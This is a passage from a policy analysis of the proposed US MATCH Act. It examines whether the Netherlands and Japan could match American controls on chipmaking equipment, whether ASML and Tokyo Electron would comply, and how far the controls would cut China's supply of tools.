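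Agreeing to American requests has also become harder for allied governments to defend at home. CSIS points to American tariffs, threats against a NATO ally (apparently a reference to Greenland), and the Dutch government's 2025 intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. CSIS argues that the intervention was partly a result of American pressure, and that China's response disrupted supplies as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. A minister who imposed new controls at Washington's request would have to explain to parliament why they would not lead to similar disruption.

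### Japanese power over machines, factories and repairs

Japan's controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Under Article 48, the cabinet specifies kinds of goods and destinations for which exports could threaten international peace and security, and exporters then need permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The article does not mention Wassenaar. Because the article covers destinations as well as goods, the cabinet could name China, but it chose not to in 2023.

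Under the act, a cabinet order lists broad categories of goods, and a METI ordinance sets the technical thresholds within each category. Chipmaking equipment was already a category in 2023, so METI could add its 23 types by amending the ordinance. Amending either one does not require a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. METI normally has to publish a draft and accept comments for at least 30 days, and it usually gives companies about two months to prepare before a new rule takes effect.

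METI can also put spare parts on the list. Article 25 of the act covers technology for designing, making or using listed goods, and "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. A Tokyo Electron engineer may therefore need permission to teach Chinese technicians to maintain a listed machine, but probably not to repair it without passing on any controlled technology. CSIS's study found that Japan, like the other allies it examined, controls services only where they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

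Japan is better placed than the Netherlands to act against named organisations. METI publishes a list of foreign buyers it suspects of involvement in weapons programmes, and it can notify an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. In October 2025 it extended these powers to more types of goods that might contribute to conventional weapons. METI would still find it hard to include chipmakers such as CXMT unless it could link them to military production.

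The act also contains sanctions powers that can cover services. Japan has used the act since 2022 to ban exports to named Russian organisations, and in 2024 it extended such bans to some companies in China that it accused of helping Russia. The government could use these powers against a Chinese chip factory for other reasons only if it showed that doing so contributed to an international effort for peace, or if the cabinet decided that Japan's own peace and security required it. In the second case, the government would also have to seek the Diet's approval afterwards. Japan could do this without asking 26 other governments, but the move would be openly hostile towards China.

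The table compares what each government can do under existing law.

| What a matching control would have to cover | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A type of machine | Yes, under the EU list or a ministerial regulation | Yes, under a METI ordinance or cabinet order |
| Every buyer in China | In practice, by refusing each application | Yes, by naming China or refusing each application |
| Named chip factories | Through licence decisions on listed goods; otherwise mainly through EU sanctions | Through licence decisions on listed goods; otherwise through a weapons link or sanctions |
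| Spare parts, software and technical information | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed |
| Hands-on repairs | Only with a weapons or military link, or through EU sanctions | Only with a weapons link, or through sanctions |
| Goods sold from a subsidiary's factory abroad | Generally no | Generally no |

Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and this gap has already weakened one of its export controls. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited in CSIS's study. Without such a rule, the move was legal. For chipmaking equipment, existing American rules already close part of this gap.

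METI's licensing decisions matter as much as its control list. According to the study, Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to its new controls. METI could adopt one without changing the act, and only the ministry and the affected companies might know.

### What the Japanese companies stand to lose

CSIS's commentary names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets. Including Canon is misleading, because it makes no immersion DUV scanners and its ordinary lithography machines print much coarser patterns. Canon also sells a newer machine that presses fine patterns into the resist like a stamp, but exporting it to China already requires a Japanese licence.

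Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells immersion scanners for advanced chip production. It sells only a handful a year, so it would lose far less than ASML under a countrywide control. But Nikon has been trying to regain customers and is developing a new immersion scanner for later in the decade. If ASML had to leave the Chinese market and Nikon did not, Chinese fabs would have a strong reason to help Nikon grow. Washington therefore needs Japan to act even though Japanese companies sell so few of these scanners.

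Tokyo Electron has the most to lose, because it earns so much of its revenue in China. The original bill named cryogenic etching, a very low-temperature process that Tokyo Electron has developed to make deep holes in memory chips. The company also makes wafer-bonding machines, so the defence bill's controls on bonding tools may affect it too, depending on how BIS defines them.

Some of Tokyo Electron's losses would come from restrictions on ASML. A fab usually connects each new scanner to a machine that coats and develops the resist, and Tokyo Electron most often makes that machine. If Chinese fabs can no longer buy immersion scanners, they will need fewer of these machines, whatever controls Japan adopts.

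Screen, the leading supplier of cleaning equipment, may be less exposed to countrywide controls. The April texts of the bill require these controls mainly for equipment that China cannot yet produce to a comparable standard, and Chinese companies already make cleaning machines in quantity. A ban on supplying particular Chinese factories could still hurt Screen, because it might cover cleaning machines. Screen also has reason to fear any restriction because Chinese customers could replace it with a domestic supplier more easily than they could replace ASML.

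*U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reports that equipment suppliers were already reconsidering their exposure to China in July. Even so, the four Japanese companies may not agree on controls. Tokyo Electron might accept strict rules if Lam Research and Applied Materials faced identical ones. Nikon, which has little Chinese business to protect, might see an opportunity if only ASML faced restrictions.

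### Why Tokyo has been quieter

The Japanese government has been much less vocal than the Dutch, with no prominent public campaign comparable to Sjoerdsma's trips to Washington or the Dutch parliament's letter. A clear official Japanese position on the MATCH Act is hard to find. That does not mean Tokyo accepts the bill, since Japanese officials often prefer to handle disputes with Washington in private, and the foreign press follows ASML far more closely than Tokyo Electron.

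One explanation, from CSIS, is that both allies have restricted sales discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. Silence is especially useful to Japan now. In September 2026 it protested against new Chinese measures that would limit its exports of a chemical used in chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Endorsing the bill could invite more such measures, while denouncing it would mean a public quarrel with the United States, on which Japan depends for its defence.

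Japan may also be benefiting from Dutch efforts. If Sjoerdsma persuades Congress to drop or soften the bill, Tokyo Electron gains without Japanese ministers having to ask for the change. This is only an inference from Japan's interests, but it is consistent with how American and European politicians discuss the bill, which is mostly as a measure against ASML.

Japanese exporters are hearing that they may have to choose. In *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff*, Hamamoto (2026) writes that the bill would force Japan to decide within a fixed period. In an October update, *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), he explains what exporters of chipmaking tools should check before the bill passes. Hamamoto runs TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that markets export-control services, so he has a commercial reason to stress urgency. His articles are evidence of concern in the industry but not of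 government policy.

Japan's past behaviour suggests that it would rather adjust its own rules than confront the United States. It accepted the 2023 understanding, adopted further controls in 2025 and never campaigned publicly over its objections. But it declined to announce a ban on servicing when the Biden administration asked for one. If METI quietly tightened its licensing decisions, that would be consistent with both Japan's cooperation and its reluctance to announce a ban.

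### Whether either could meet the deadline

A CSIS commentary argues that new controls would require extensive, slow legislative work in the Netherlands and Japan, but experience suggests that controls on machines would not. The table shows how long each government took to bring a control into force after announcing it.

| Control | Announced | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: advanced immersion scanners and some deposition tools | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 177 |
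| Japan: 23 types of equipment | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 114 |
| Netherlands: older immersion scanners | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 |
| Netherlands: certain measuring and inspection systems | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 76 |
| Japan: further additions | 31 January 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 117 |

Four of the five would have fitted within the defence bill's 150 days, and all five within the committee text's 240. If President Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. To finish by then on its 2025 timetable, Japan would have to publish a draft by about 2 February, which could be difficult if officials had not yet decided what to control. Under the original bill's 60-day review, the final list might not appear until 1 March, leaving 90 days. METI would then have to shorten the comment period or give companies less time to prepare.

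The figures leave out the bargaining before each announcement. The Dutch control on older scanners took effect overnight, but almost 11 months after the American measure it followed. The 2023 controls came after months of private talks. The ministries can write a list quickly once ministers agree on it, so a 150-day deadline mainly limits the time for persuading ministers.

A full legal ban on hands-on servicing would take longer. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government could easily pass such a law in five months, and EU sanctions would need every member state's agreement. CSIS's commentary is right about the legislative burden. Washington could avoid this problem by accepting that refusing to license parts, software and technical information has the "same practical effect".

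### Why neither wants to move alone

The Dutch and Japanese governments have tended to act together, announcing their controls 23 days apart in 2023 and 16 days apart in 2025. The usual explanation is that they fear backfilling, in which one country's companies make the sales that another country's controls block.

That danger is limited between the Netherlands and Japan. ASML and Nikon both make immersion scanners, and ASM International competes with Japan's Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric in equipment that deposits films one atomic layer at a time. In most other fields, one country leads and the other barely competes. American and Chinese competitors threaten Tokyo Electron more than Dutch ones do, and Nikon could not quickly build enough scanners to replace ASML.

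Political exposure probably matters more. If the Netherlands or Japan acted alone, China could concentrate its response on that country. When both act within a few weeks of each other, China has to divide its response or confront two important suppliers at once. Each government can also tell its companies and parliament that it is part of a wider arrangement and not simply following American orders.

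The MATCH Act's effect on this calculation depends on how strictly Washington enforces it. Under strict enforcement, an ally that adopts matching controls early need not worry much about the other refusing, because American controls will apply to the other country's companies. But if Washington grants another reprieve, the ally that matched early will have given up sales and angered China for nothing. Given the 2024 exemptions, a cautious government would wait for the other to commit and for proof that American officials intend to enforce the law.

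But waiting is risky too, because a Dutch refusal alone could prevent certification and, on a literal reading of the committee text, leave Japanese engineers needing American licences. Japan therefore has a reason to want a Dutch agreement, and the Netherlands has some bargaining power over both Japan and the United States.

### What Washington could offer

The most valuable inducement for the Dutch government would be a written assurance from the United States that Dutch officials would make all export decisions on Dutch machines, with no additional American licence required. This would answer the objection to extraterritorial reach, and the United States might give up little by offering it. In return, the Dutch government could adopt a confidential presumption of denial for exports to advanced fabs.

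Agreeing on how many factories to include would be harder. Washington could let ASML keep servicing scanners at fabs that make chips for cars and household goods, but not at fabs that supply Huawei. This would be much closer to the current Dutch approach, but American officials would have to trust Dutch judgements about what each factory produced.

Japan would probably care more about equal treatment. It could ask Washington to apply the same limits to Lam Research and Applied Materials as to Tokyo Electron, and to ensure that South Korean suppliers did not take the lost sales. It could also ask for help securing materials that China might withhold. Both allies would welcome lower tariffs, which the House Select Committee on the CCP has suggested offering. But an administration that values tariffs for other reasons may be reluctant to lower them.

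The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree to announce their measures on the same day, so that neither ally would have to go first. Washington could make its own new restrictions conditional on theirs, which would protect American companies too. Šefčovič's offer of closer coordination, Jetten's call for "a common solution" and Dutch membership of Pax Silica all leave room for such an arrangement.

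BIS is poorly equipped to negotiate matching controls with the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS reports that the agency has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who worked out earlier agreements. Negotiators on both sides would need detailed technical knowledge to decide which spare parts or software updates matter to an advanced fab. Within 150 days, the three governments could more easily agree on a short list of machines and a private understanding about licences than on the full set of controls over factories and servicing that the bill describes.

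## Whether companies would obey without their governments' consent

ASML has already obeyed a 2023 American licensing rule on its NXT:1980Di scanner, which Dutch controls did not yet cover (Bits&Chips, 2023). The company told analysts that the scanner was "off limits for a handful of fabs" but that most of its Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence (Bits&Chips, 2023).

The earlier rule was easy to obey because ASML lost only a few buyers and the Dutch government did not tell it to ignore the Americans. ASML would lose much more business under the MATCH Act, which Dutch ministers are fighting. Whether ASML and Tokyo Electron would obey this time depends on what Washington could do to them, how much of the damage would fall on American chipmakers, and whether The Hague or Tokyo would go beyond objecting and order the two companies to deliver.

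### How the companies have behaved so far

In October 2022, BIS restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese fabs. ASML went further than the rules required and told its American staff not to serve any customers in China until it had worked out what the rules meant, but its other engineers kept working. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Congress that allied toolmakers still had people on site at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei (McGuire, 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*).

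When US law exempts ASML, the company follows the Dutch government's lead. On the day BIS published its December 2024 rule, ASML (2024) said that its exports of immersion scanners to the newly listed fabs could be affected if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment, but it did not offer to stop those exports on the US government's wishes alone.

In 2019, Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers said they would not supply Chinese companies that Washington had blacklisted, although no law required this, according to Oman Observer's *Top Japanese chip firms honour US blacklist of Chinese companies*. An executive at an American chipmaker said that Japanese companies could in theory replace their American rivals in China, but that this would be very difficult "considering a US backlash".

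This restraint did not last as the blacklist grew. McGuire cites congressional figures showing that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not freely supply. The 2019 list was much shorter, so Tokyo Electron may have kept the exact terms of its original promise. Still, both companies seem to treat a legal duty very differently from an American request.

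### ASML's American parts, staff and customers

ASML's DUV scanners get their light from lasers that the company makes in San Diego, at the former Cymer, an American firm it bought in 2013. According to ASML's *San Diego at a glance*, the site has its own research department and factory. ASML also runs worldwide support for its DUV light sources from there. IO+'s *ASML negotiates with US over tariffs* (2025) reports that other parts go from the Netherlands to San Diego for further work, then back to Veldhoven, where ASML builds them into machines. A factory in Connecticut makes other modules.

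ASML doesn't publish the American share of a scanner's value. Bits&Chips reported that before the 2023 rule, ASML's machines fell outside American jurisdiction because their American content was below 25 per cent. That figure gives a rough upper limit for controlled parts, but it is a poor measure of dependence, since a scanner can't work without a light source, however small the laser's share of the price.

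About 19 per cent of ASML's employees worked in the United States in 2024, according to its *2024 Tax Report*. The Netherlands has 70 per cent of the research and development staff, and American subsidiaries employ most of the rest. American law binds ASML's staff in the United States directly, even without the foreign direct product rule. The October 2022 controls require a licence for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China, even when nothing they handle is American (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). ASML can send a Dutch engineer to Shanghai instead, but that engineer might need help from laser specialists in San Diego, whom ASML cannot easily replace.

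Access to the American market gives Washington less leverage. CSIS estimates that the United States provided roughly 16 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue, or about €5.2 billion, compared with €9.5 billion from China. The figure understates American influence somewhat, because American chipmakers also buy scanners for factories abroad. ASML could not fall back on European customers either, since it says it sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026 (Shilov, 2026).

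Washington could collect fines from ASML without Dutch help, because the company owns factories in the United States. The harshest penalty is a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a company with goods or technology covered by American export law. BIS issued one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, in April 2018. ZTE relied on American chips and announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then had the order lifted in exchange for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. ASML would probably last longer than ZTE on the parts it had in stock, but it could not keep building scanners normally.

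TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a Dutch report that the Netherlands itself could also face American sanctions if it refused. The April texts of the MATCH Act provide for controls on equipment and servicing, but not for sanctions on an allied country.

### Tokyo Electron has more substitutes

McGuire says Tokyo Electron's advanced machines, like ASML's, rely on sophisticated subsystems that only American companies make. He does not name the subsystems or estimate their share of the machines' value, and Tokyo Electron publishes no figure. One likely candidate is the radio-frequency generator, which powers the plasma in an etching machine.

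Yet Japan has its own makers of generators, gas valves, vacuum pumps and the chucks that hold wafers in place. McGuire himself calls Japan and the United States the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and says that toolmakers often design machines to accept competing suppliers' versions. He was explaining how Chinese toolmakers get around American controls by buying Japanese parts. A Japanese toolmaker could switch to Japanese parts more easily, though it would have to test each new part with its customers, who dislike any change to a machine that works.

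North America accounts for only about a tenth of Tokyo Electron's sales. China's share is much larger, although the company expected it to fall from 40 per cent in late 2024 to about 30 per cent in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Sees China Sales Dropping to 30% in 2025* (2025). Tokyo Electron has a research centre in New York state and a factory in Minnesota, but its whole business does not depend on any American site the way ASML's depends on San Diego.

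Washington has less leverage over Tokyo Electron than over ASML through parts and staff, but more through competition. Lam Research and Applied Materials could take much of Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition business in American fabs, whereas no American company could replace ASML there. Nikon may be the hardest company to reach through components, because it makes its own lenses and can buy its lasers in Japan.

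### Why parts are a stronger lever than jurisdiction

If BIS restricted exports of light sources, it would not have to trace chips or claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine, which are the two weaknesses of the foreign direct product rule. The San Diego factory would have to stop shipping the light sources or break the law on American soil.

A component control can also stop a delivery before it happens. Under the product rule, ASML could deliver the scanner and then contest the penalty, perhaps for years, while the fab used the machine. Without the light source, ASML cannot finish the scanner. A Dutch court or minister could order ASML to honour a contract, but could not make a factory in California ship the light source.

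The same approach could cover servicing, which BIS's product rules for equipment mostly don't cover. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. It suggests restricting the American components and software that engineers use for this work. The laser is a good target because fabs regularly have to replace its discharge chamber as it wears out.

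The most immediate weakness is the supply of American parts already abroad. ASML's San Diego plant can legally ship light sources to Veldhoven today, and the MATCH Act would give the company months of warning. ASML held inventories of about €11 billion at the end of 2024, though it does not say how much of that was American. A company that meant to resist could stockpile lasers and chambers before the deadline, unless BIS noticed the unusual orders and stopped them.

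ASML could also turn to a foreign substitute. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes competing DUV light sources, including ones for ASML's scanners, though it would need time to expand its output enough to supply ASML. To prevent that substitution, Washington would need Tokyo's help or would have to claim jurisdiction over the Japanese laser, which would revive the argument that component controls were meant to avoid.

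A control on light sources is also awkward to enforce, because ASML can install any light source shipped from San Diego in a scanner for Taiwan, South Korea or China. BIS could approve all shipments on condition that none ended up in China, but if ASML broke that condition, the obvious penalty would be to stop the shipments, which would also delay scanners for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

### Designing out takes years

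*Preserving the Chokepoints*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that extraterritorial controls can work in the short run but give companies a reason to remove American technology in the long run. McGuire considers it "effectively impossible" to escape the product rule this way, because every machine contains chips.

He is probably right about chips, but a company can become harder to coerce without completely escaping American jurisdiction. If ASML replaced its San Diego light sources with Japanese ones, the United States would still claim jurisdiction over the finished scanner. But it could no longer stop ASML from building the scanner, so it would lose its best means of enforcing that claim.

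Designing out American parts can take years, as the satellite industry shows. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules, which kept those with American parts off Chinese rockets. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space took about six years to develop a satellite that it said contained no such parts, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2005. But the company had overlooked some of the smallest parts. American officials later found that some of the satellite's electronic components fell under the rules, and in 2013 their American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay an $8 million penalty. Thales Alenia stopped offering the satellite.

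No public evidence shows that ASML or Tokyo Electron has started a comparable programme. The companies would have good reason to keep one secret, and outsiders could not easily tell it from replacing suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. American tariffs have given ASML a further reason to move work home. IO+ reported in April 2025 that the company was paying import duties twice on parts that passed through San Diego, although it was negotiating an exemption.

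Moving the laser factory to Veldhoven would not solve ASML's problem by itself. The Dutch parent owns 95 per cent of the group's patents, but owning them does not exempt it from export law. If BIS controlled the American know-how behind the lasers, ASML would need permission to send it to the Netherlands, and lasers built there could still count as direct products of American technology. ASML would have to develop a new design outside the United States or buy someone else's.

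### American fabs need ASML and Tokyo Electron

ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners and makes about 90 per cent of immersion scanners, according to AEI. Tokyo Electron has nearly 90 per cent of the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, Oman Observer reported. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments use this equipment in American factories, as do TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas. In July 2026, New York state's chip research centre in Albany received parts of ASML's newest EUV scanner. State officials presented the delivery as an important step towards an American centre for advanced lithography (Hess, 2026, *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research*).

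A denial order that crippled ASML would delay the chip factories that Washington has been paying companies to build. It would also affect TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most of the AI processors that American companies design. Those plants need ASML's engineers and spare parts as much as Chinese fabs do.

American trade policy already reflects this dependence. The United States exempted European chipmaking equipment from its 15 per cent tariff on EU goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *EU fab tool makers get reprieve in EU-U.S. tariffs deal*, the tariff would have raised the average price of an advanced immersion scanner from about $90 million to $103 million, and that of an EUV scanner from $265 million to $305 million. DIGITIMES reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had complained in April 2025 about a policy that promoted American fabs while taxing the foreign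 tools they needed. If the administration was unwilling to raise the price of ASML's machines by 15 per cent, it is unlikely to stop the company from producing them.

In an inquiry into chip imports, the Commerce Department asked which chips American companies could make with American equipment alone. It also asked about foreign countries' ability to "weaponize their control" over chips and equipment, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML targeted in latest round of US tariffs*.

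In an older case, the United States punished a Japanese supplier it needed. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress barred the company from the American market for three years and kept its parent, Toshiba, out of government contracts. But American electronics companies that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied hard, and the final law contained exceptions for many of them.

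On a rough calculation, whether ASML should obey Washington depends on how likely disobedience is to bring a complete cut-off. If disobeying would cost ASML only its American sales, then on 2025 figures it would lose €5.2 billion by disobeying and up to €9.5 billion by obeying, so it should disobey. But a complete cut-off would cost it all of its €32.7 billion in sales. If disobeying carries that risk, ASML should obey when it puts the chance of a cut-off above 9.5/32.7, or about 29 per cent. For 2026 the threshold is lower, about 14 per cent at the midpoint of Morningstar's estimate of the sales at risk.

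A cautious board might still put the chance of a complete cut-off below 14 per cent, because it would hurt American chipmakers. But ASML could probably sell many of the scanners elsewhere, so obeying would cost it less than calculated. Washington could also use milder penalties that would do less harm to the United States, such as fines, delays to particular parts and charges against individual managers. Few executives would risk arrest on a trip to San Diego to protect sales they could make to other customers instead.

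### TSMC and Huawei in 2020

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, immediately stopped taking new orders from it. BIS allowed 120 days for chips already in production, and TSMC shipped the last of them before that period ended in September. By then BIS had widened the rule to cover chips designed by other companies.

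Obeying the rule meant losing a major customer for TSMC, as Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. But North American customers provided about 60 per cent, and TSMC could not run or expand its fabs without machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Other customers quickly took up the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's sales rose by about a quarter in 2020. The Taiwanese government, which depends on American military support, did not contest the rule. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab on the same day that BIS announced the rule.

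The United States needed TSMC in 2020 much as it needs ASML now, and cutting TSMC off completely would have hurt American companies as much as cutting off ASML would today. TSMC still obeyed the foreign direct product rule, since it had little to gain from finding out whether Washington was bluffing.

### The Soviet gas pipeline in 1982

The Reagan administration imposed its pipeline sanctions in two stages, and the difference between them matters for ASML. In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, Washington stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This cut off the turbine rotors that General Electric made for European companies building the pipeline's compressor stations. European governments complained, but they could not make General Electric ship the rotors.

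In June 1982 the administration extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. European governments could now tell companies in their own countries to defy it. In August the British government forbade four companies to comply. The French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors that its parent had told it to hold back. Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts.

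The companies delivered, and John Brown, a Scottish engineering company, shipped its first turbines with rotors it had received before the embargo. Washington responded with denial orders that barred the companies from receiving any American goods, but within weeks it narrowed the orders to oil and gas equipment. In November, less than five months after extending the ban, President Reagan lifted the sanctions, and the allies agreed to study tighter controls on strategic trade. Caterpillar, the American maker of pipelaying tractors, had meanwhile lost most of its Soviet business to Komatsu of Japan.

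Dresser France at first obeyed Washington, and changed course only when the French government directly ordered it to. Government disapproval alone might not have been enough to make the company defy the American rule.

### Which case is closer

| | TSMC, 2020 | Pipeline suppliers, 1982 | ASML and Tokyo Electron, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Did not contest the rule | Ordered or urged delivery | The Hague objects but has not ordered delivery; Tokyo is quiet |
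| Key American inputs | Equipment throughout the fabs | Rotors and licensed designs | ASML's light sources; some Tokyo Electron subsystems |
| Business at stake | About 14% of revenue | Large contracts during a recession | Part of China's share, about 20% for ASML and 30% for Tokyo Electron |
| Other customers | Took up the capacity | Scarce | More orders than ASML can fill |
| American need for the company | High | Low | High |
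| Result | Stopped supplying Huawei | Delivered; sanctions lifted | – |

ASML's commercial position is much closer to TSMC's than to that of the European companies in 1982. ASML relies on inputs that it cannot replace soon, and it has other customers waiting. The European companies had few alternatives to their Soviet contracts, and their governments wanted the gas as well as the jobs.

The politics look more like 1982, with Dutch ministers rejecting the American claim to jurisdiction and other EU governments supporting them. American policy also looks inconsistent in both cases. In 1982 the United States was selling grain to the Soviet Union while telling Europeans not to sell it turbines. Dutch critics now point out that the American government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, IO+ reported.

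The Dutch government shares much of the American concern about Chinese military technology, and it has responded to the MATCH Act by lobbying in Washington. If it does no more than lobby, ASML will probably comply with the American rules, as TSMC did. A Dutch government order to deliver would change ASML's legal position and give its managers a defence, as the French government's order did for Dresser France. But ASML would still lack American light sources, so it might keep servicing scanners in China for a while and deliver any new ones it could finish from parts in stock. Tokyo Electron could continue for longer before running short of parts, but the Japanese government is much less likely to order it to defy the United States.

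### How BIS would find out

BIS would have little trouble noticing a new immersion scanner, because ASML makes few of them, reports its sales by region every quarter, and needs a team of engineers to install each one. Governments and companies can still disagree about where a machine is. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration confronted ASML with its suspicion that one of the company's most advanced machines had reached China. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) identifies the machine as an EUV scanner and reports that ASML said this was impossible.

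Servicing is far harder to detect. About 22 per cent of ASML's employees work in Asia, and an engineer who lives in Shanghai can visit a fab without crossing a border. A spare part may fit in a suitcase, and advice given by phone leaves no customs record. American officials can inspect a Chinese factory only if the Chinese commerce ministry agrees, and the ministry has no reason to help them catch ASML breaking the rules.

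BIS would therefore rely on people inside the companies and their supply chains. Staff in San Diego would see requests for laser parts and might ask where the parts were going. American competitors would have a strong incentive to report sales they were barred from making. Outside laboratories can also help. In 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently for a Chinese customer acting on Huawei's behalf. TSMC had obeyed the 2020 rule as it understood it, and neither it nor BIS had stopped the chip from reaching Huawei.

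BIS is a small agency for this work, with a budget of about $191 million in 2024 and only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. The staff losses that CSIS describes have weakened it further. McGuire, who wants BIS to control servicing by allied companies, asked Congress to give the agency more money, technical staff and classified computer systems to enforce such rules.

Recent penalties have been large but slow to arrive. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million because its South Korean subsidiary had sent equipment to SMIC without licences, mostly in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments, but less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue. In 2023 Seagate, an American-run maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei.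 Seagate had decided that the 2020 product rule did not cover its drives, while its two competitors, one of them Japan's Toshiba, had stopped selling to Huawei.

Those cases could embolden companies or deter them. Seagate kept most of the money from its forbidden sales, and BIS took years to act against either company. But the Seagate case showed that a company cannot safely rely on its own narrow reading of a product rule, and by fining Bosch in June 2026, BIS showed that it will pursue a European company over European goods. ASML could not hide regular servicing of SMIC's scanners from its thousands of American employees for long, though it could probably hide, or fail to notice, an engineer in Shanghai talking a former customer through a repair.

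## What full compliance would do to Chinese chipmaking

If every Dutch and Japanese toolmaker obeyed American rules, Chinese fabs would lose their main alternative to American suppliers. How much that would hurt them depends on what Chinese toolmakers can supply and how long the machines already in China would keep working without support from their makers.

### How much backfilling took place

The clearest evidence of backfilling concerns Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list when they bought equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such companies between 2022 and 2024, while the three big American toolmakers' sales to them fell by 56 per cent. The committee's figures work out to a loss of about $1 billion in annual sales for the American companies and a gain of at least $2.8 billion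 for the other two.

Much of that gain was not backfilling in the strict sense. ASML accounted for about 70 per cent of the two companies' 2024 sales to these customers, and it has no American rival in scanners. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials, but it would have made some of its sales anyway. The lists also grew over the period, so some of the increase came from existing customers that Washington had added to them.

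Chinese buyers often replaced a forbidden American machine with a permitted American one. Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. But its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, because newer companies bought from it before Washington listed them. Companies on the February 2025 lists provided 20 per cent of two American toolmakers' 2024 revenue and 19 per cent of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. From 2021 to 2024, BIS also approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC and denied 22.

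China bought nearly $34 billion worth of tools from Japan between 2020 and 2024, according to Chinese customs data cited in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* Trade statistics exaggerate the shift away from American suppliers, because the three American companies build many of their machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 per cent in 2025, but the companies still earned about $19 billion in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

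CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a data paper from late 2024, found that the three companies' revenue had grown faster in China than elsewhere in every year since 2016. Backfilling has therefore mattered most to a few advanced fabs, while the rest of China's chip industry has kept buying American machines.

### A simple model of the cut in supply

A rough formula shows why allied participation matters so much:

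cut in supply = share of tools covered × rate of compliance × part that cannot be replaced

The table works it through twice for strict controls on sales to all Chinese fabs, with illustrative figures.

| Illustrative figures | US controls alone | With Dutch and Japanese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tools covered | 40% | 80% |
| Rate of compliance | 90% | 85% |
| Part that cannot be replaced | 25% | 60% |
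| Cut in supply | 9% | 41% |

Only the first row is based on much data. China spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment for its fabs in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The five largest toolmakers' sales in China, including servicing, equaled about three-quarters of that sum, and the American companies among them made roughly half of those sales.

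Covering twice as many tools makes the cut more than four times as large, because fabs can no longer replace an American etching machine with a Japanese one. If Chinese toolmakers improved until fabs could replace all but 35 per cent of the covered tools, the cut with allied participation would fall from 41 to 24 per cent.

The formula counts tools by value and so treats them as interchangeable, but a new production line without scanners cannot make chips, however many etching machines it has. Lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, Nikkei Asia reported. If the controls cover every foreign immersion scanner, stop 95 per cent of sellers' shipments and leave fabs unable to replace 95 per cent of what they lose, China's supply of these scanners would fall by about 90 per cent. New advanced lines would then have to depend on scanners that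 China already owns.

### The scanners already in China

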